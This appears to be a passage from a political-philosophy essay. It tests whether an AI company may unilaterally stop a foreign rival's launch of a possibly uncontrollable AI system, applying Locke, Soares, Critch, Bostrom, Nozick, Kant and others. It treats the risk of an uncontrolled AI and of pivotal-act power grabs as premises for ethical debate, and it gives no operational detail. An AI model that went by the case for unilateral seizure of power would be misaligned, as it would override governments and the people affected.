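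A company that could stop every rival everywhere, for as long as it liked, would have the rest of the world largely in its power. For Locke, seeking absolute power over others is enough to start a state of war, and he says of the thief that "his pretence" does not matter. By "pretence" Locke means a professed purpose, so Soares's promise to hand over the future afterwards is a pretence even if it is sincere. People who had only the company's word that it would keep this promise would be entitled to resist.

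### A rival abroad and two governments that decline

Suppose researchers at Alder, an American company, conclude that a foreign rival, Birch, is a week or less from starting an AI system that Birch cannot control. Birch's researchers think they can control it. Alder shows its evidence to both governments, which consider it and decline to act. Alder has some way of stopping the launch. May it do so?

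Soares suggests in a 2022 essay that Alder may act if there is no competent public effort and Alder will not use its success to decide everyone's future. Two governments that had carefully examined the evidence might count as such an effort. Critch would have Alder show its evidence to more people, and would change his answer only if other institutions took over the job of acting. Bostrom's unilateralist's curse also counts against Alder acting, because two governments with the same evidence have held back. It counts for less if they held back for fear of losing a technological lead, since that fear is not evidence about whether the system is safe.

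Locke would say no, because Birch has not attacked anyone or declared a plan to, and a quarrel with foreigners is in any case for Alder's government to pursue or drop. His answer would change if Birch meant to use the system to subjugate other people and Alder found out too late to tell anyone. Alder's staff could then defend themselves and others. His answer might also change if officials had refused to act because Birch had bribed them.

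On Simmons's view, Alder's staff may still have their natural right, so the question is whether Birch is doing wrong. If Birch's engineers had warned of a one-in-ten chance of disaster and its managers had gone ahead anyway, a Lockean who counts reckless endangerment as a breach of the law of nature could hold that Alder's staff may intervene. If Birch had taken every reasonable care, there would be no offence to punish, and Alder's staff would have to argue that they may stop an innocent threat.

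Nozick is probably the most favourable to Alder, because he lets anyone stop a sufficiently risky act. But he also lets people resist a procedure that is unreliable or that they have had no chance to examine, so Birch could demand to see how Alder reached its conclusion. Alder would have a strong case if independent experts had checked its method and agreed with the result, but almost none if it kept the method secret.

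Suárez and Pufendorf would not let Alder punish Birch for anything Birch had done, since neither is the other's superior. They do allow defence against an attack, so Alder could help to stop the system if it had begun to harm people. Anyone who shares Soares's fears will say that waiting until then would be too late. Vattel would let a nation act for its own safety, so he would allow Alder's government to act, but not Alder itself.

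Hobbes would tell Alder's staff that they left such decisions to their sovereign, and that it has decided. If the sovereign could no longer protect them, they could again do whatever they thought would save their lives. That freedom would not put Birch in the wrong, and Birch's staff would have just as much right to fight back.

Müller's theory is about punishing crimes, so applying it to a launch that has not happened requires extending it. If both governments had failed to protect basic rights, Alder's staff would share the duty to protect them with the rest of humanity, and owning better computers would give them no priority. They ought to take the case to a fair international body. It is unclear whether Müller would let Alder act if nobody could assemble such a body within a week.

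Kant would forbid Alder to act even if it was right about the danger, because Alder would be forcing its own judgement on Birch in an honest dispute. Alder's staff may publish their evidence and press both governments to accept a common judge. If Birch agreed to a judge, lost and launched anyway, those with authority to enforce the ruling could stop Birch and ask Alder for help.

Kant also discusses a shipwrecked man who saves his life by pushing someone else off a plank. He says that the man does wrong but that no law can punish him, because the threat of a death sentence cannot outweigh the certainty of drowning. If someone at Alder stopped the launch because he was certain he would otherwise die, Kant might excuse him from punishment too. The excuse would not cover a director who thought the danger was one in ten, and it would not oblige Birch to let either of them succeed.
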